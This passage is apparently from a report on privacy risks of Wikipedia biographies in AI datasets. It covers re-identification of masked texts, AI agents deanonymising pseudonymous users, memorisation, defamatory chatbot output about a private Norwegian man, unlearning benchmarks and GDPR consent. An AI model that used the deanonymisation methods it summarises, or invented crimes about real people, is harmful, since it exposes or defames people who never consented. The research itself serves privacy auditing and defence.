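The last step mostly involves looking things up. The upper rows apply to someone whose medical record a hospital has masked and not shared, while the last row applies to the footballer, whose original article is easy to find online.

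The upper rows probably don't show the highest possible results either. With the non-biography articles available, the first search found a document containing the missing detail for 53% of the masks, but the model restored fewer than 8% of them. The model was rather small and failed to find or use much of that information.

### Biographies as tools for unmasking other texts

Charpentier and Lison also trained the search and gap-filling parts of their system on Wikipedia biographies, then applied them to 127 human rights judgments and 298 clinical notes about invented patients. The search part did better on the judgments than on the biographies, perhaps because judgments follow a set structure.

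The model restored fewer than 1% of the direct identifiers when it could consult related court documents but not the judgment itself, and 29% when it had the original judgment. Charpentier and Lison then had another program rank the 127 applicants' names for each judgment. The right name was in the top ten for 28% of the fully masked texts, against about 8% for random guessing. Adding the original judgment raised this to 61%.

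A dataset of biographies can teach software how personal details fit into sentences, and the software can apply this to texts about other people. There is little evidence of anything worse. The same material also helps protect privacy. Papadopoulou and colleagues used Wikidata to compile long lists of job titles, religions, causes of death and similar terms, so that masking software would detect revealing words that are not names.

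### Counting the people who are left

A success rate gives the share of people an attack named correctly, but not how close it came to naming the others. Huang, Haffari and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Privacy Auditing*, propose a measure that lists the candidates for each text, much as k-anonymity does for a row in a table.

The attacking software gives every candidate a probability of being the person a text describes. The auditor takes, say, 100 trial texts whose subjects are known. For each text, the auditor adds up the probabilities, starting with the most likely candidate and stopping once the true person is included. The auditor then sorts the 100 totals and uses the 96th smallest (101 × 0.95, rounded up) as a cut-off. For a new text, the auditor lists every candidate whose running total does not exceed the cut-off, with the aim that the list includes the true person 95% of the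 time.

Huang and colleagues tried this on 500 biographies from a Wikipedia-based corpus, with 1,000 candidates. Simple text matching named the right person 36% of the time, and the median list had 264 people on it. Having a language model pick out clues first raised the success rate to 42% and shortened the median list to 189, though a different language model barely helped. The long median list does not mean that everyone was well hidden, since text matching correctly named more than a third of the people. The 95% guarantee is an average over many texts and does not apply to any one person.

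The list of candidates also depends heavily on what the attacker knows. For the human rights judgments, the median list contained all 1,268 cases when the candidate profiles gave only basic facts about each case, but one when they included keywords from the case. Any risk figure for a masked text therefore has to come with a description of what the attacker is assumed to know.

### People the masking was not meant for

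Masking software usually protects one person, the subject of the text. The crime victim and the actor's child appear in articles about somebody or something else. Oh and colleagues built a test called SPIA to measure how well masking protects such people. It covers 7,040 personal details about 1,712 people in 144 human rights judgments and 531 invented online posts. A language model reads each masked text, lists the people in it and tries to work out 15 kinds of detail about each one, including name, age, occupation and family relationships. The protection score is the share of details that the model can no longer work out.

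They calculate the score in two ways, and the choice matters for a child mentioned in a parent's biography. Suppose an actor's biography reveals nine details about the actor and two about the child, and after masking the model can still infer three of the actor's details and both of the child's. Pooling the details gives a score of 55%, because six of the eleven are protected. Averaging the scores for each person gives 33%, because the actor scores 67% and the child scores zero. The pooled score obscures the child's lack of protection because it gives less weight to people with fewer details in the text.

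One standard masking tool removed 99.7% of the direct identifiers from the judgments, but it protected only 33% of the personal details from being inferred by the model. Much of what the model inferred was evident from context, such as someone's sex or role in the case, so this does not mean that it could name two-thirds of the people. Guessing a health condition or a religion from similar clues is a separate danger.

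Oh and colleagues also tested a method that repeatedly rewrites a text to protect one chosen person. In the judgments, where that person was the applicant, the gap was largest for one model, which protected 47% of the applicant's details but only 36% of the details of everyone in the text. In the short online posts, the pattern was reversed. Rewriting "Married life with Lisa" as "Life with others" to protect the author also protected Lisa.

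None of the texts came from Wikipedia. An article about a crime, like a court judgment, describes the offender, the victim and the witnesses separately, so the victim probably faces the worse pattern. The child, who has one line in the actor's biography, may be closer to Lisa. If a builder wants to protect the actor, the software may well remove the child's name as a clue to the actor's identity, which would protect the child by accident.

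### Pseudonymous editors and AI agents

The closest evidence on whether an encyclopedia's editors can be identified comes from other websites. Lermen, Paleka and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, studied 338 users of Hacker News, a technology forum, who had linked to their own LinkedIn pages. They summarised each person's posts, removed names, links and usernames, and gave the summary to an AI agent that could search the web. The agent correctly named 226 of the 338 people (67%) and named the wrong person 25 times. In nearly all the other cases it gave no name. Each attempt cost between one and four dollars.

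Lermen and colleagues acknowledge that their targets, Hacker News users who linked to their own LinkedIn pages, were easier to identify than most pseudonymous users. For ethical reasons, they ran no tests on users who were really trying to hide. Wikipedia editors should be harder still to identify, because they write about other subjects in an impersonal style, while forum users talk about their jobs and opinions. But an editor who has spent ten years improving articles on one town, one school and one profession has revealed three quasi-identifiers without writing about themselves, and talk pages are less impersonal than articles. Lermen and colleagues conclude that practical obscurity, the protection that American judges saw in scattered paper records, no longer covers pseudonymous users online.

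In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) studied how much masking helps against such agents. They wrote 822 artificial interviews based on the public web pages of real people who had introduced themselves on Reddit, a discussion site. The interviews hinted at who these people were without naming them. The five best systems identified 47% to 48% of the people.

Wen and Li then took 143 interviews that at least one system had already solved and masked the names with a standard tool, which changed 0.4% of the characters. Average success fell from 75% to 62%, and at least one of the 12 systems still succeeded on 85% of the interviews. Replacing identifying details with false ones lowered the average further, to 34%, although some systems detected the contradictions and treated them as transcription errors. This method would not suit a dataset of biographies, which needs accurate details.

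The 85% applies only to interviews that had already failed the test, so it is not a general rate. Wen and Li also examined 1,250 real interviews that the AI company Anthropic had published without names, and found 43 matches they could confirm, or 3.4%. They could only include artificial interviewees who had put themselves on the public web. The subject of a biography is much more like these interviewees than like the average interviewee.

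Wrong answers can cause harm too. When the right person appeared in the search results but the system still answered wrongly, it named a specific individual in 82% of cases. An agent looking for the editor behind a controversial change to the prime minister's article could accuse someone who has never edited Wikipedia.

### The contamination critique

*The Conundrum of Trustworthy Research on Attacking Personally Identifiable Information Removal Techniques* (Ochs and Habernal, 2026) is the most serious challenge to this research. It argues that most of the reported success rates are too high because the model had either read the original text during its training or been tested on facts that were already public. Restoring a masked name under those conditions does not show that the masking was weak.

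In 2023, Constantinos Patsakis and Nikolaos Lykousas reported that GPT-3, an early OpenAI language model trained on Wikipedia, recognised 59% of famous people from masked descriptions that volunteers had rewritten from Wikipedia. Ochs and Habernal found that a later model gave the same answers from a few key words, without the masked text. They also noticed that one masked description, of an actress and activist famous for a film franchise, fits both Emma Watson and Angelina Jolie. If a model guesses Watson, its answer is scored as a success or a failure depending on which of them the researchers had in mind, although the masking is identical.

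AI models can sometimes identify people whose names have been removed from a text. One team identified the parties in five of seven Swiss court rulings after giving a model newspaper articles that named them. Another team trained a model on unmasked documents, then had it fill in the missing names in masked copies, and it guessed up to 18% of them correctly. When the team trained the model on the masked copies instead, it guessed none correctly.

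The studies Ochs and Habernal criticise include two experiments on Wikipedia biographies. Charpentier and Lison acknowledge that the original texts are online and may have been in their model's training data. Morris and colleagues thought this unlikely to have affected their results, because WikiBio is a tiny part of their models' training data and the models scored 0% before being trained on the task. Ochs and Habernal are not convinced, because the network could identify some people with 95% of the words masked. They suspect that it had memorised the structure of the sentences.

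The 0% score is weak evidence against memorisation, because a model that had memorised every biography would also score zero until it was trained to match texts to infoboxes. In their favour, Morris and colleagues tested on biographies that they had kept out of their own training, so any memory would have to come from the models' earlier, general training. They also have another explanation for the 95% cases, which is that their masks left punctuation and word counts visible. The published figures can't separate the effect of memory from the effect of these clues.

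Ochs and Habernal then ran their own test on texts that a model was unlikely to have seen. They used 28 Czech court notices, whose web links the courts delete within 30 days, and transcripts of 41 little-watched travel videos uploaded after the model's release. They masked the personal details with standard software and gave the model three guesses at each one. It restored 19% of the details in the videos and 5.5% in the court notices.

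Most of those successes required little clever inference. In one court notice, the masking software caught a name in two places but missed it in a third, and the model copied it from there. In the videos, the software left in "I Love NY gift shop", which let the model work out where the family was. The model never recovered the names of the people who made the videos, and the names it did guess correctly there belonged mostly to public or religious figures, such as Buddha. For the Czech names, it guessed common ones such as Jan Novák, so on this measure a man with that name would be at the greatest risk, even though such a common name does little to identify him.

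The test was small, and the model had one prompt and no web search, so 5.5% and 19% are not upper limits. Ochs and Habernal expect that models can sometimes infer what masking has removed, and they recommend that a human check the output of masking software before release. They argue that nobody can measure the danger openly, because a sound test needs private documents that no model has read, and researchers cannot publish those. Their own ethics board refused them permission to use leaked documents. They see artificial documents as a poor substitute, because the model that writes them may share tendencies, and even training text, with the model that attacks them.

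### Wikipedia as a stand-in for private documents

Researchers use Wikipedia biographies for this work because they are free, plentiful and full of personal details, and because the right answers are known. The critique implies that we can conclude little from the results about medical records or letters. An 80% success rate that depends on having the original text does not apply to a file that only a hospital holds. The 6% rate that Charpentier and Lison measured without background documents does not apply either, since their model may have memorized some of the answers.

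The error runs in both directions. Encyclopedia articles follow templates and leave out most of the small, odd details found in a private letter, so software that masks a biography well may miss identifying details in a social worker's notes. The method of Morris and colleagues also needs a profile of each person to mask against, which Wikipedia supplies in the infobox but most private archives lack.

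Ochs and Habernal object that the experiments gave the attacker an unrealistic advantage, either a model that had read the original article or a copy of the article to consult. But anyone who wants to identify the footballer from a masked version of his article really has that advantage. Wen and Li found that three openly available models could name 15% to 28% of their interviewees from memory, with no web search, and they treat this as a danger in its own right. A model's use of memory spoils a test of masking software, but the person it names is identified either way.

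Removing names from a biography dataset still stops a search for the footballer's name from turning up that file, and stops a program from pulling the names of actors' children out of a table. The experiment in which a model trained on masked documents guessed no names suggests that removal also helps when the text is used for training, at least for people whose names are not in the model's other training data. The child and the victim are more likely to benefit, because few other sources mention them. But anyone who traces the text back to the live article can still find their names there.

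### The legal test

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, applies only to personal data, so it does not cover truly anonymous information. Under Recital 26, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the law, a person is identifiable if the organisation holding the data, or anyone else, has means of identifying them that are reasonably likely to be used. That likelihood depends partly on cost, time and the technology available. Ochs and Habernal complain that this test does not define the attacker. People who design encryption plan for opponents with future computers, while someone who masks a text has to guess what is "reasonably likely" now.

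The Court of Justice of the European Union refined the test on 4 September 2025, in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the shareholders and creditors of a collapsed Spanish bank. It passed some of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte with codes in place of names, and only the agency could link the codes to people. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees the EU's institutions, decided that the agency should have told the commenters that Deloitte might receive their comments.

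The judges held that data with codes in place of names may not be personal data in a recipient's hands if the recipient has no reasonable means of finding out who the people are. If the recipient could reasonably identify them, for example by checking the data against other sources, it remains personal data. The judges also held that the duty to inform people must be judged from the position of the organisation collecting the data, at the time of collection. The agency knew who the commenters were, so it could not avoid the duty by arguing that Deloitte did not. The case arose under the separate data protection law for EU institutions, which defines personal data in the same way as the GDPR.

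This ruling helps a hospital that shares coded records far more than it helps someone who masks names in Wikipedia biographies. Deloitte had no key to the codes, but anyone who receives a masked biography can use the original article as the key. Searching for a phrase finds the article in seconds for free, so the footballer almost certainly remains identifiable. The dataset builder also started with his name, and so was handling personal data at least until the masking was finished.

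An older standard leads to the same result. In 2014, the Article 29 Working Party, the predecessor of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), published an opinion on anonymisation with three criteria. Nobody should be able to single out a person in the data, link the data to other records about them, or infer information about them. A masked biography probably fails all three. Ochs and Habernal cite a legal analysis which found that, on the strictest reading, a useful text can hardly ever be anonymous while somebody keeps the original. Dataset builders cannot delete the original Wikipedia articles.

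The EDPB has since drafted Guidelines 02/2026 on anonymisation. Drafts can change after consultation, and even final guidelines cannot override the Court's reading of the law, so the 2025 ruling is the firmer basis for a decision.

The relative test matters most for pseudonymous editors. A builder who holds only edits under a username may be unable to identify the person behind it, and after *EDPS v SRB* could argue that the data is not personal in the builder's hands. That argument was stronger when identifying the person behind an account took an investigator many hours. An attempt now costs a few dollars, so the means of identification look much more likely to be used, though no one has yet measured how often they would work on Wikipedia's editors. The argument is weaker still for editors who mention their job or home town on their user pages, since a builder who copies those pages also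 holds information that helps identify them.

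## What happens when biographies are used to train and test models

When a developer trains a model on the footballer's article, information from its four sentences is spread across billions of numbers, so nobody can open the finished model and find the sentences there. The model may later give a stranger the facts, correctly or in garbled form, or it may never produce them. If a researcher uses the same article in a test, the footballer's details stay in a readable file, often beside whatever models have written about him. Publishing that file can put a list of true and false claims under his name on the internet.

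### What a model retains about a person

If a name and a town often occur together in the training text, training makes the model more likely to produce the town after the name. Memorisation is a model's ability to reproduce specific text or facts from its training data. Staufer (2025), in *What Should LLMs Forget?*, distinguishes word-for-word copying from approximate memorisation, in which a model reproduces the content in different words. Approximate memorisation matters more for biographies, because a date of birth reveals the same information however the sentence is worded.

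According to the review of earlier experiments in *FictionalQA* (2025), the best-supported influence on whether a model memorises a passage is how often the passage occurs in the training data. Larger models also memorise more, and *ParaPO* (2025) notes that the effect is stronger for factual tasks than for reasoning. But a model can memorise a passage that occurs only once. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) searched the training data of an open model called Comma for passages the model had copied while writing without a prompt. The opening of the median passage occurred 25 times, and 40% of the openings occurred at least 100 times, but 18% occurred only once.

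Some people appear in web data far more often than others. In their sample of captioned images, Hong and colleagues found about 113,000 entries that mentioned celebrities, an average of roughly two or three per celebrity, but Donald Trump's name came up more than twice as often as any other. Facts about the prime minister likewise reach a model from thousands of sources, while facts about the footballer come from one short article and the websites that copied it.

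### Famous and obscure people

Staufer measured this difference directly, with a test that checks whether a model links a person to a fact more strongly than a guess would explain. The test fills a sentence such as "[name]'s occupation is ..." with the true answer and with 100 answers that belong to other people. It then measures how surprising the model finds each version (the negative logarithm of its probability). To allow for guesses based on how a name sounds, it repeats the measurement with scrambled versions of the name. Staufer's formula also compares the person with a neutral "This person's", but at the setting he chose that term cancels out, which leaves:

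score = average surprise after the scrambled names − surprise after the real name

Suppose a model gives "footballer" a probability of 20% after the real name and 2% after each scrambled one. The score for "footballer" is the natural logarithm of the ratio, 10, or about 2.3. If "teacher" gets 5% and 4%, its score is about 0.2. The model has memorised the fact if the true answer has the highest score.

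Staufer tested whether language models had memorised five basic facts, such as occupation and place of birth, about 200 people from Wikidata, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. The 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, had memorised 38.8% of the facts about the well-known people and 22.4% of those about the lesser-known ones. Only three of the 100 lesser-known people had no memorised facts. These figures come from a strict count that penalises a model for failing on some wordings of a sentence. When one successful wording was enough, the rate for well-known people rose above 80%. The looser count may matter more in practice, since someone who wants a fact can ask more than once.

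The models in that study are small by current standards. In *The Model Knows Your Project, Not You*, Li and Shi (2026) asked 36 frontier and near-frontier models what they could say about 4,685 people and things without searching the web. They counted a model as recognising someone only if it gave a specific, correct fact that was not in the question.

| Group | Average share of the 36 models that recognised them |
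|---|---|
| Nobel, Turing and Fields prize winners | Above 95% |
| Working researchers | 40% |
| Gold medallists at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 12% |
| People on the author list of OpenAI's GPT-5 system card | 9% |
| Invented people | 2% or less |

Li and Shi conclude that models recognise people through named works, such as a paper or a software tool, much more than through honours or membership of a large team. This is mildly reassuring for pseudonymous editors, whose usernames appear mostly in long lists of contributors.

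Li and Shi tested whether models recognized 258 news events from 2021 to 2023 and compared the results with Wikipedia page views. Peak page views alone explained 34% of the variation in recognition, and how long the attention lasted added less than five percentage points. They attribute this to the many documents that a burst of interest produces at once. This could be bad for crime victims, because a crime that filled the newspapers for one week could stay in models long after people stopped reading about it. However, the study measured recognition of events and did not test the names of people involved.

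For people without a public profile, it is hard to tell a model's memorised facts from its guesses. In *What Do LLMs Associate with Your Name?*, Staufer and Morehouse (2026) had 303 EU residents check what GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, produced for their names. It got 11 of 50 traits right at least 60% of the time, including gender, hair colour and languages. Staufer and Morehouse point out that it also predicted blue eyes correctly, although brown is the most common eye colour in the world, but blue is a reasonable guess for many European names.

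The models were usually right about dates of birth and citizenship but much less reliable on family facts, even for famous people. Precision on step-parents was often below 20%, though xAI's Grok-3 reached 71% on mothers' names. A chatbot asked about the actor's child might well give a wrong name, which protects this child but could expose another. *Auditing a KB Elicitation of Frontier LLM Knowledge* (2025) is also somewhat reassuring. It examined a large database of facts that researchers had extracted from a frontier model by prompting, and the entries for people under ten raised no privacy concerns on any dimension it checked.

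### When the live article changes

A false sentence can reach a model after Wikipedia's editors have deleted it, just as the Seigenthaler hoax stayed on websites that had copied it. Suppose the footballer's article said for three weeks that he had served a ban for match-fixing, and the Wikimedia Foundation made a dump during those weeks. Any later training run that uses the dump, or a dataset built from it, includes the accusation.

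If a model is trained on an old Wikipedia dump that contains a false accusation, also training it on a newer dump does not necessarily correct the error. Wikipedia's editors remove false claims by deleting them and seldom write that they were false, so the newer dump often adds no text that contradicts the accusation. If other websites copied the old version, the accusation may also appear in the training data more often than the corrected article.

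A test based on an old copy can mark correct answers wrong. If editors have corrected the footballer's year of birth since the copy was made, a model that gives the right year scores lower than one that repeats the mistake. *LLMPEDIA* (2026), which checks model-written encyclopedia articles against sources from early 2026, says its verdicts may shift as Wikipedia changes.

### False statements about private people

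A chatbot can also produce false claims that never appeared in any article. The best-documented European case concerns Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian who has never held public office or attracted public attention. When he asked ChatGPT who he was, it answered that he had murdered two of his sons, aged 7 and 10, had tried to murder the third, and was serving 21 years in prison. None of this had happened, but the answer was right about his home town and that he has three sons. The age gap between the two boys in the story was also close to the real one, according to the complaint that noyb (2025), a Vienna privacy group, filed for him with Norway's data protection authority on 20 March 2025.

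The complaint accuses OpenAI of breaching the GDPR's accuracy principle, which obliges organisations to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data. It asks the authority to order OpenAI to delete the output and adjust the model, and suggests a fine. Holmen had already written to OpenAI and received what the complaint calls a "template-answer".

OpenAI replied publicly that it had since updated the version of ChatGPT that produced the story (DLN News, 2025). The newer version searches the web and no longer repeated the murder story, but a few further searches on Holmen's name produced other errors. In an earlier noyb complaint about a person's date of birth, OpenAI said it could not correct such data and could only block certain prompts, according to heise online's *ChatGPT turns man into murderer*.

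No authority has yet ruled on Holmen's complaint. noyb had argued that the Norwegian authority should handle it because OpenAI's small Dublin office made no real decisions about the model, but by 30 June 2025 Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) was the lead authority. noyb still listed the complaint as pending in late November 2026, 20 months after filing it.

The complaint does not show where the true details came from. They may have been in the training data, or the model may have guessed them, since Trondheim is one of Norway's largest cities. The answer reads like the opening of an encyclopedia article about someone notorious. Models are trained on a lot of text like that and could learn from it how to introduce a person without learning anything true about this one, but nobody has shown that this happened here.

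A more specific danger is that a model may mistake people who appear in articles about crimes for the offenders. heise online reports that a chatbot described a long-serving court reporter as a criminal because it confused him with people in the cases he had covered. The victim's name also appears beside the offender's name and the description of the crime, so a model that mixes up their roles would falsely identify the victim as the offender to strangers.

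Newer models make fewer detectable errors of this kind. *LLMpedia* (2026) describes how GPT-5-mini wrote about a million encyclopedia articles from memory, starting with a few topics and moving on to the subjects that each article mentioned. Among subjects that Wikipedia also covers, the share of claims that sources supported fell from 94% one step from the starting topics to 56% six steps away. Fewer than 2% of the claims were false at any distance, and nearly all of the drop came from claims that the researchers could neither confirm nor refute. When such claims are about a private person, only that person or their family could check them.

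Some developers now test models for defamation before release. The team behind Apertus, a family of openly published models, tried to make its newest version invent lawsuits about real private people or write partly false biographies of them. *Apertus 1.5* (2026) reports that the model refused the vast majority of these requests, though results varied a good deal by language and name. The remaining answers carried disclaimers or were too vague to connect with a real person.

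### Benchmarks that check biographies

Biographies are convenient for measuring how often a model makes things up because they contain many small facts that researchers can check. FActScore, which Min and colleagues published in 2023, has a model write a person's biography, splits the text into single claims and checks whether Wikipedia supports each one. If a model writes that a footballer was born in 1961, played for two named clubs and later managed the national team, it has made four claims. If his Wikipedia article supports three of them, the score is 75%. ChatGPT scored 58% at the time, and 66% when it could look things up, according to *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026).

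A claim that a four-sentence article doesn't support may still be true, so the score penalizes biographies of obscure people more heavily. Later tests still suggest that models are worse on obscure subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) tested long answers on subjects other than people, and GPT-5 scored 0.74 to 0.88 on popular subjects and 0.50 to 0.63 on rare ones. *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* (2026) deliberately includes obscure subjects, as the ADAM database did, and took a third of its 90 Chinese Wikipedia entries from those with fewer than 1,000 views a month.

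A published benchmark of this kind can contain invented statements about real people as well as their names. For English, *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents* uses the biographies in HALoGEN, an openly available collection of model answers annotated to show which claims Wikipedia supports. The label beside each invented statement stops a careful reader from believing it, but a later web crawl could copy the statement without the label, much as builders of biography corpora drop Wikipedia's footnotes. *LLMpedia*'s articles are on a public website, with a prominent warning that a page does not prove its subject exists.

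Researchers could publish less without weakening their tests much. They could release the names and scores but share the false sentences only on request, or include obscure people only if they have died. Anyone who wanted to reproduce the result could still generate new biographies from the same names.

### Benchmarks that test forgetting

Machine unlearning means changing a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never seen certain data. Testing it requires facts that the model has learned, and well-known people are an easy source. The Real-World Knowledge Unlearning benchmark (RWKU), which Jin and colleagues published in 2024, tests methods for removing what a model has learned about public figures, using fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and prompts designed to get around the removal. Staufer objects that it covers only high-profile people and a narrow set of facts, such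 as occupation and date of birth. This makes the benchmark less useful for studying the people most likely to ask for deletion, but it also means that it reveals little about anyone.

*PPU-Bench* (2026) uses a language model to turn Wikipedia material on public figures into profiles of basic, ordinary and sensitive information. The sensitive part covers controversies, traumatic experiences, legal events and anything else the person might not want others to spread. The researchers checked each fact against Wikipedia by hand. The benchmark tests a realistic request, since someone may want a model to forget their trauma but remember their career. But to build it, the researchers had to compile a verified list of the things each person would most like people to forget. A prime minister's scandals belong in public debate anyway, but including an actor's childhood trauma is harder to justify.

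Researchers can avoid this problem by using invented people. *TOFU* (Maini et al., 2024) trains a model on facts about fictional authors and then tries to make it forget some of them. Nobody's privacy is at stake, and the researchers know exactly what the model saw. *Hubble* (2025) uses a similar method to study memorisation, adding fictional biographies to the training data. These include a nationality, birthplace, date of birth, university, occupation, email address and identity number.

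Invented people are better for studying how repetition affects memorisation, or whether an unlearning method works at all. They are a weaker stand-in for someone like a prime minister, whose facts are scattered over thousands of documents and connected to facts about parties, laws and other politicians. *Hubble* also inserted real biographical text, from European court records, alongside the artificial kind. Invented people cannot show whether a model is accurate about real ones, since there are no real facts to compare its answers with. To test that, researchers can ask volunteers to check a model's answers about themselves, as Staufer and Morehouse did.

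### What deletion can achieve

How much the footballer can get deleted depends on where the text has reached.

| Stage | What someone can remove | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Live page | Editors can delete the text, and the oversight team can hide it from the page's history | Every copy made before then |
| Dump | Later dumps leave the text out | Dumps that people have already downloaded |
| Derived dataset | Its maintainers can publish a new version without him | Older downloads, and datasets that others built from them |
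| Trained model | The developer can retrain it, adjust it or filter its answers | Anything the adjustment or filter misses, and copies of openly released models |

Removing a person's data is hardest once a model has been trained on it. A search engine can drop a link from its index on request. Staufer cites figures showing that Google received about 47,000 such requests a month in the first five years, 84% of them from private individuals. A model, however, has no entry for the footballer that its developer could delete. Retraining from scratch without his data would work, but it is expensive, and few developers would do it for one person.

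Approximate methods adjust the existing model to make the unwanted answers less probable. They do not guarantee that the information is gone, and people can often recover it with further training or carefully worded prompts. Somebody must also list what the model should forget, and the footballer could hardly do that without first finding out what it has memorised. Staufer built his test partly to produce such lists.

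Further training can also cause a model to reveal personal details that it did not reveal before. *Privacy Ripple Effects from Adding or Removing Personal Information* (2025) found 177 email addresses that models began to reproduce only after training on other text. When the researchers removed the later passages that shared fragments with those addresses and repeated the training, all but 10 stopped appearing. A developer who has checked that a model does not reveal the footballer's details may have to check again after every update.

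Filtering a model's answers takes less work than changing the model, but it leaves the model as it was. A filter on a name also affects everyone who shares it. After a chatbot slandered a court reporter, its operator blocked his name completely. This ended the false accusation, but it also made the chatbot useless for finding anything he had written.

At present, a promise about future models is often the most a person can get. The DPC (2026) treated one complaint as settled after a company that trains AI models agreed to filter the complainant's verified personal data out of future training runs and not to train on content from their account. The complainant had used the right to object, which European law gives people over some uses of their data. Because the company needed verified details to filter by, this remedy suits people who know about the problem and come forward, but does little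 for a child whose parents have never heard of the dataset.

### Does a trained model contain personal data?

If a model contains personal data, a person's request for erasure can apply to the model itself, and a company that stores or shares the model is handling personal data. Otherwise, the person's rights cover only what users type in and what the model produces.

In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued in a discussion paper that large language models store no personal data. Simmons & Simmons' *Do LLMs actually store data?* explains the reasoning. Before training, software breaks text into short fragments and turns them into numbers, and the model keeps statistical relationships between fragments instead of names or sentences. Personal data may appear in an answer, but on this view only through the interaction of the user's prompt and the model's output. Denmark's authority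 took a similar position.

The weakness in this argument is that a model can still reassemble a name that has been split into fragments. If training makes each fragment very probable after the one before it, the model will reliably produce the full name when asked. Staufer's measurements show that some models reproduce facts about some people in this way.

In Opinion 28/2024, adopted on 17 December 2024, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) said that models trained on personal data "cannot, in all cases, be considered anonymous" (quoted in Varytimidou, *Operational impacts of the EDPB's opinion on data protection in AI models*). It said authorities should assess, for each model, how likely it is that someone could extract personal data using means reasonably likely to be used. In *EDPB weighs in on key questions on personal data in AI models*, Lölfing counted 16 uses of "case by case"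 and 161 of "may" or "might" in the opinion, and expects national authorities to reach different results.

The Hamburg authority seems to have given up its view. In May 2025 a German consumer organisation asked the Higher Regional Court of Cologne to stop Meta from training on public posts by Facebook and Instagram users. According to two people in the courtroom, cited by Pesch in *AI hot mess*, the head of the authority abandoned his earlier position at the hearing. The official minutes record that he spoke but not what he said. The court allowed the training the next day. In August a court in Schleswig-Holstein dismissed a similar application because it was not urgent.

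Courts have looked more closely at what models store when deciding copyright cases. On 11 November 2025 a regional court in Munich ruled for GEMA, the German music rights society, against OpenAI. The court found that song lyrics were physically fixed in the models because users could reproducibly extract them (European Audiovisual Observatory, 2026). It rejected a separate claim that this violated the songwriters' personal rights, according to CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI*. The same court found memorisation again in July 2026, in GEMA's case against the music generator Suno. An English judge had reached the opposite result on an image model in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, holding that its weights had never contained a copy of the photographs. But Getty had not claimed that the model had memorised any particular work (Taylor Wessing, *Regional Court of Munich I*, 2025), so the two courts disagreed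 partly because they had different evidence.

These rulings do not interpret the GDPR, but they make it hard to argue that a model can never contain what it was trained on. They also support the EDPB's case-by-case approach, because memorisation varies so much between models and people. In Staufer's test, Mistral Small, a French model, had memorised no facts about 46 of the 100 lesser-known people, compared with three for the smaller Llama model. The footballer's data could be in one company's model but not another's, and he could find out only by having them tested.

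The dispute matters less for false statements. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that a made-up biography of an identifiable person is personal data once the chatbot produces it, whatever the model stores. An EDPB task force on ChatGPT concluded in May 2024 that a company must follow the accuracy principle even if errors are technically difficult to prevent. It is unsettled whether a company can comply by filtering the answers or has to correct the model.

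## Consent: who could give it, and to what

Masking, filtering and deletion limit the damage after someone has copied a person's data. A dataset builder could also ask the person first, but builders who use encyclopedia text seldom do. They usually rely on other permissions: the editors have licensed the text, the website may allow crawlers, and users of the platform that hosts the dataset accept its terms. The footballer gave none of these permissions and may not know they exist.

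### What counts as consent

Under the GDPR, consent is valid only if it is freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, according to the EDPB's *Consent under GDPR* (2026). People must also be able to withdraw it at any time, as easily as they gave it.

Consent is free if the person can refuse without being worse off. The footballer could turn down a university's request without consequence. The pseudonymous editor would have less freedom if an encyclopedia accepted edits only from people who also agreed to AI training. The EDPB gives the similar example of a photo-editing app that requires users to consent to location tracking, which it doesn't need for editing photos.

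Consent is specific only if the person can accept one purpose and refuse another. Lebret and colleagues built WikiBio to train software that writes the first sentence of a biography, and six years later other researchers used it to test masking software. If the footballer had consented to the first use, that consent would not have covered the second. A builder who publishes a dataset for anyone to download can't list its future purposes, and so can't get specific consent to them.

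Informed consent requires the dataset builder to tell the article's subject who will use his data, which data they will use, for what purpose, and that he can withdraw consent. He must then do something that clearly expresses agreement. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count, so even if he has known about the article for ten years and never complained, he has not consented. For data on health, religion and similar matters, he must make an express statement, for instance by email or on a form.

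Withdrawal is the hardest condition of consent to meet, because it does little about existing copies and trained models. Anyone asking for the footballer's consent would have to explain this to be honest.

The actor's child is too young to decide, so a parent would have to. That parent could be the actor, who may have mentioned the child in interviews and may see publicity differently than the child will at 20.

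### Whose permission covers what

Wikipedia's editors release their text under the Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike licence (CC BY-SA). It lets anyone copy, adapt and share the text, including commercially, provided that they credit the creators, note any changes and release adaptations under the same terms. The licence covers only copyright and closely related rights that the licensor has authority to license, and it expressly excludes "publicity, privacy, and/or other similar personality rights". An editor can therefore license a sentence about the footballer's later job, but not the footballer's privacy rights.

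Copyright does not protect facts, so a dataset builder who extracts only a person's date of birth, home town and clubs may not need the licence, even though those details identify them.

Although the licence excludes privacy rights, people who grant it agree, "to the extent possible", not to assert their own privacy rights where this would stop others from using the text. A pseudonymous editor who mentions a home town on a user page may therefore find it harder to object when someone republishes that page. This clause probably does not amount to consent under the GDPR, because it is not tied to a particular purpose and the licence is irrevocable. Re-users must remove an editor's credit on request, as far as is reasonably practicable, but the licence gives the footballer no similar right.

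A robots.txt file lists the pages that a website's owner wants automated crawlers to avoid. The Internet Engineering Task Force's standard for these files, *Robots Exclusion Protocol*, describes them as rules that crawlers "are requested to honor" and states that they are not a form of access authorisation. The European Data Protection Board's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (July 2026) states that the absence of a robots.txt file is not consent. But the draft gives weight to an objection, and advises builders to skip sites that clearly oppose scraping. Many builders who use Wikipedia never encounter the file, because they download a dump (a bulk copy of its content) instead of crawling the site.

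Finally, a builder who puts a corpus on a hosting platform accepts that platform's terms, and people who download the corpus may have to accept them too. The terms can require the builder to have the right to share the material and allow the platform to remove it. The footballer is not a party to these terms, though they may give him somewhere to complain.

| Person | Own consent to AI re-use | Copyright licence | Website signals and platform terms |
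|---|---|---|---|
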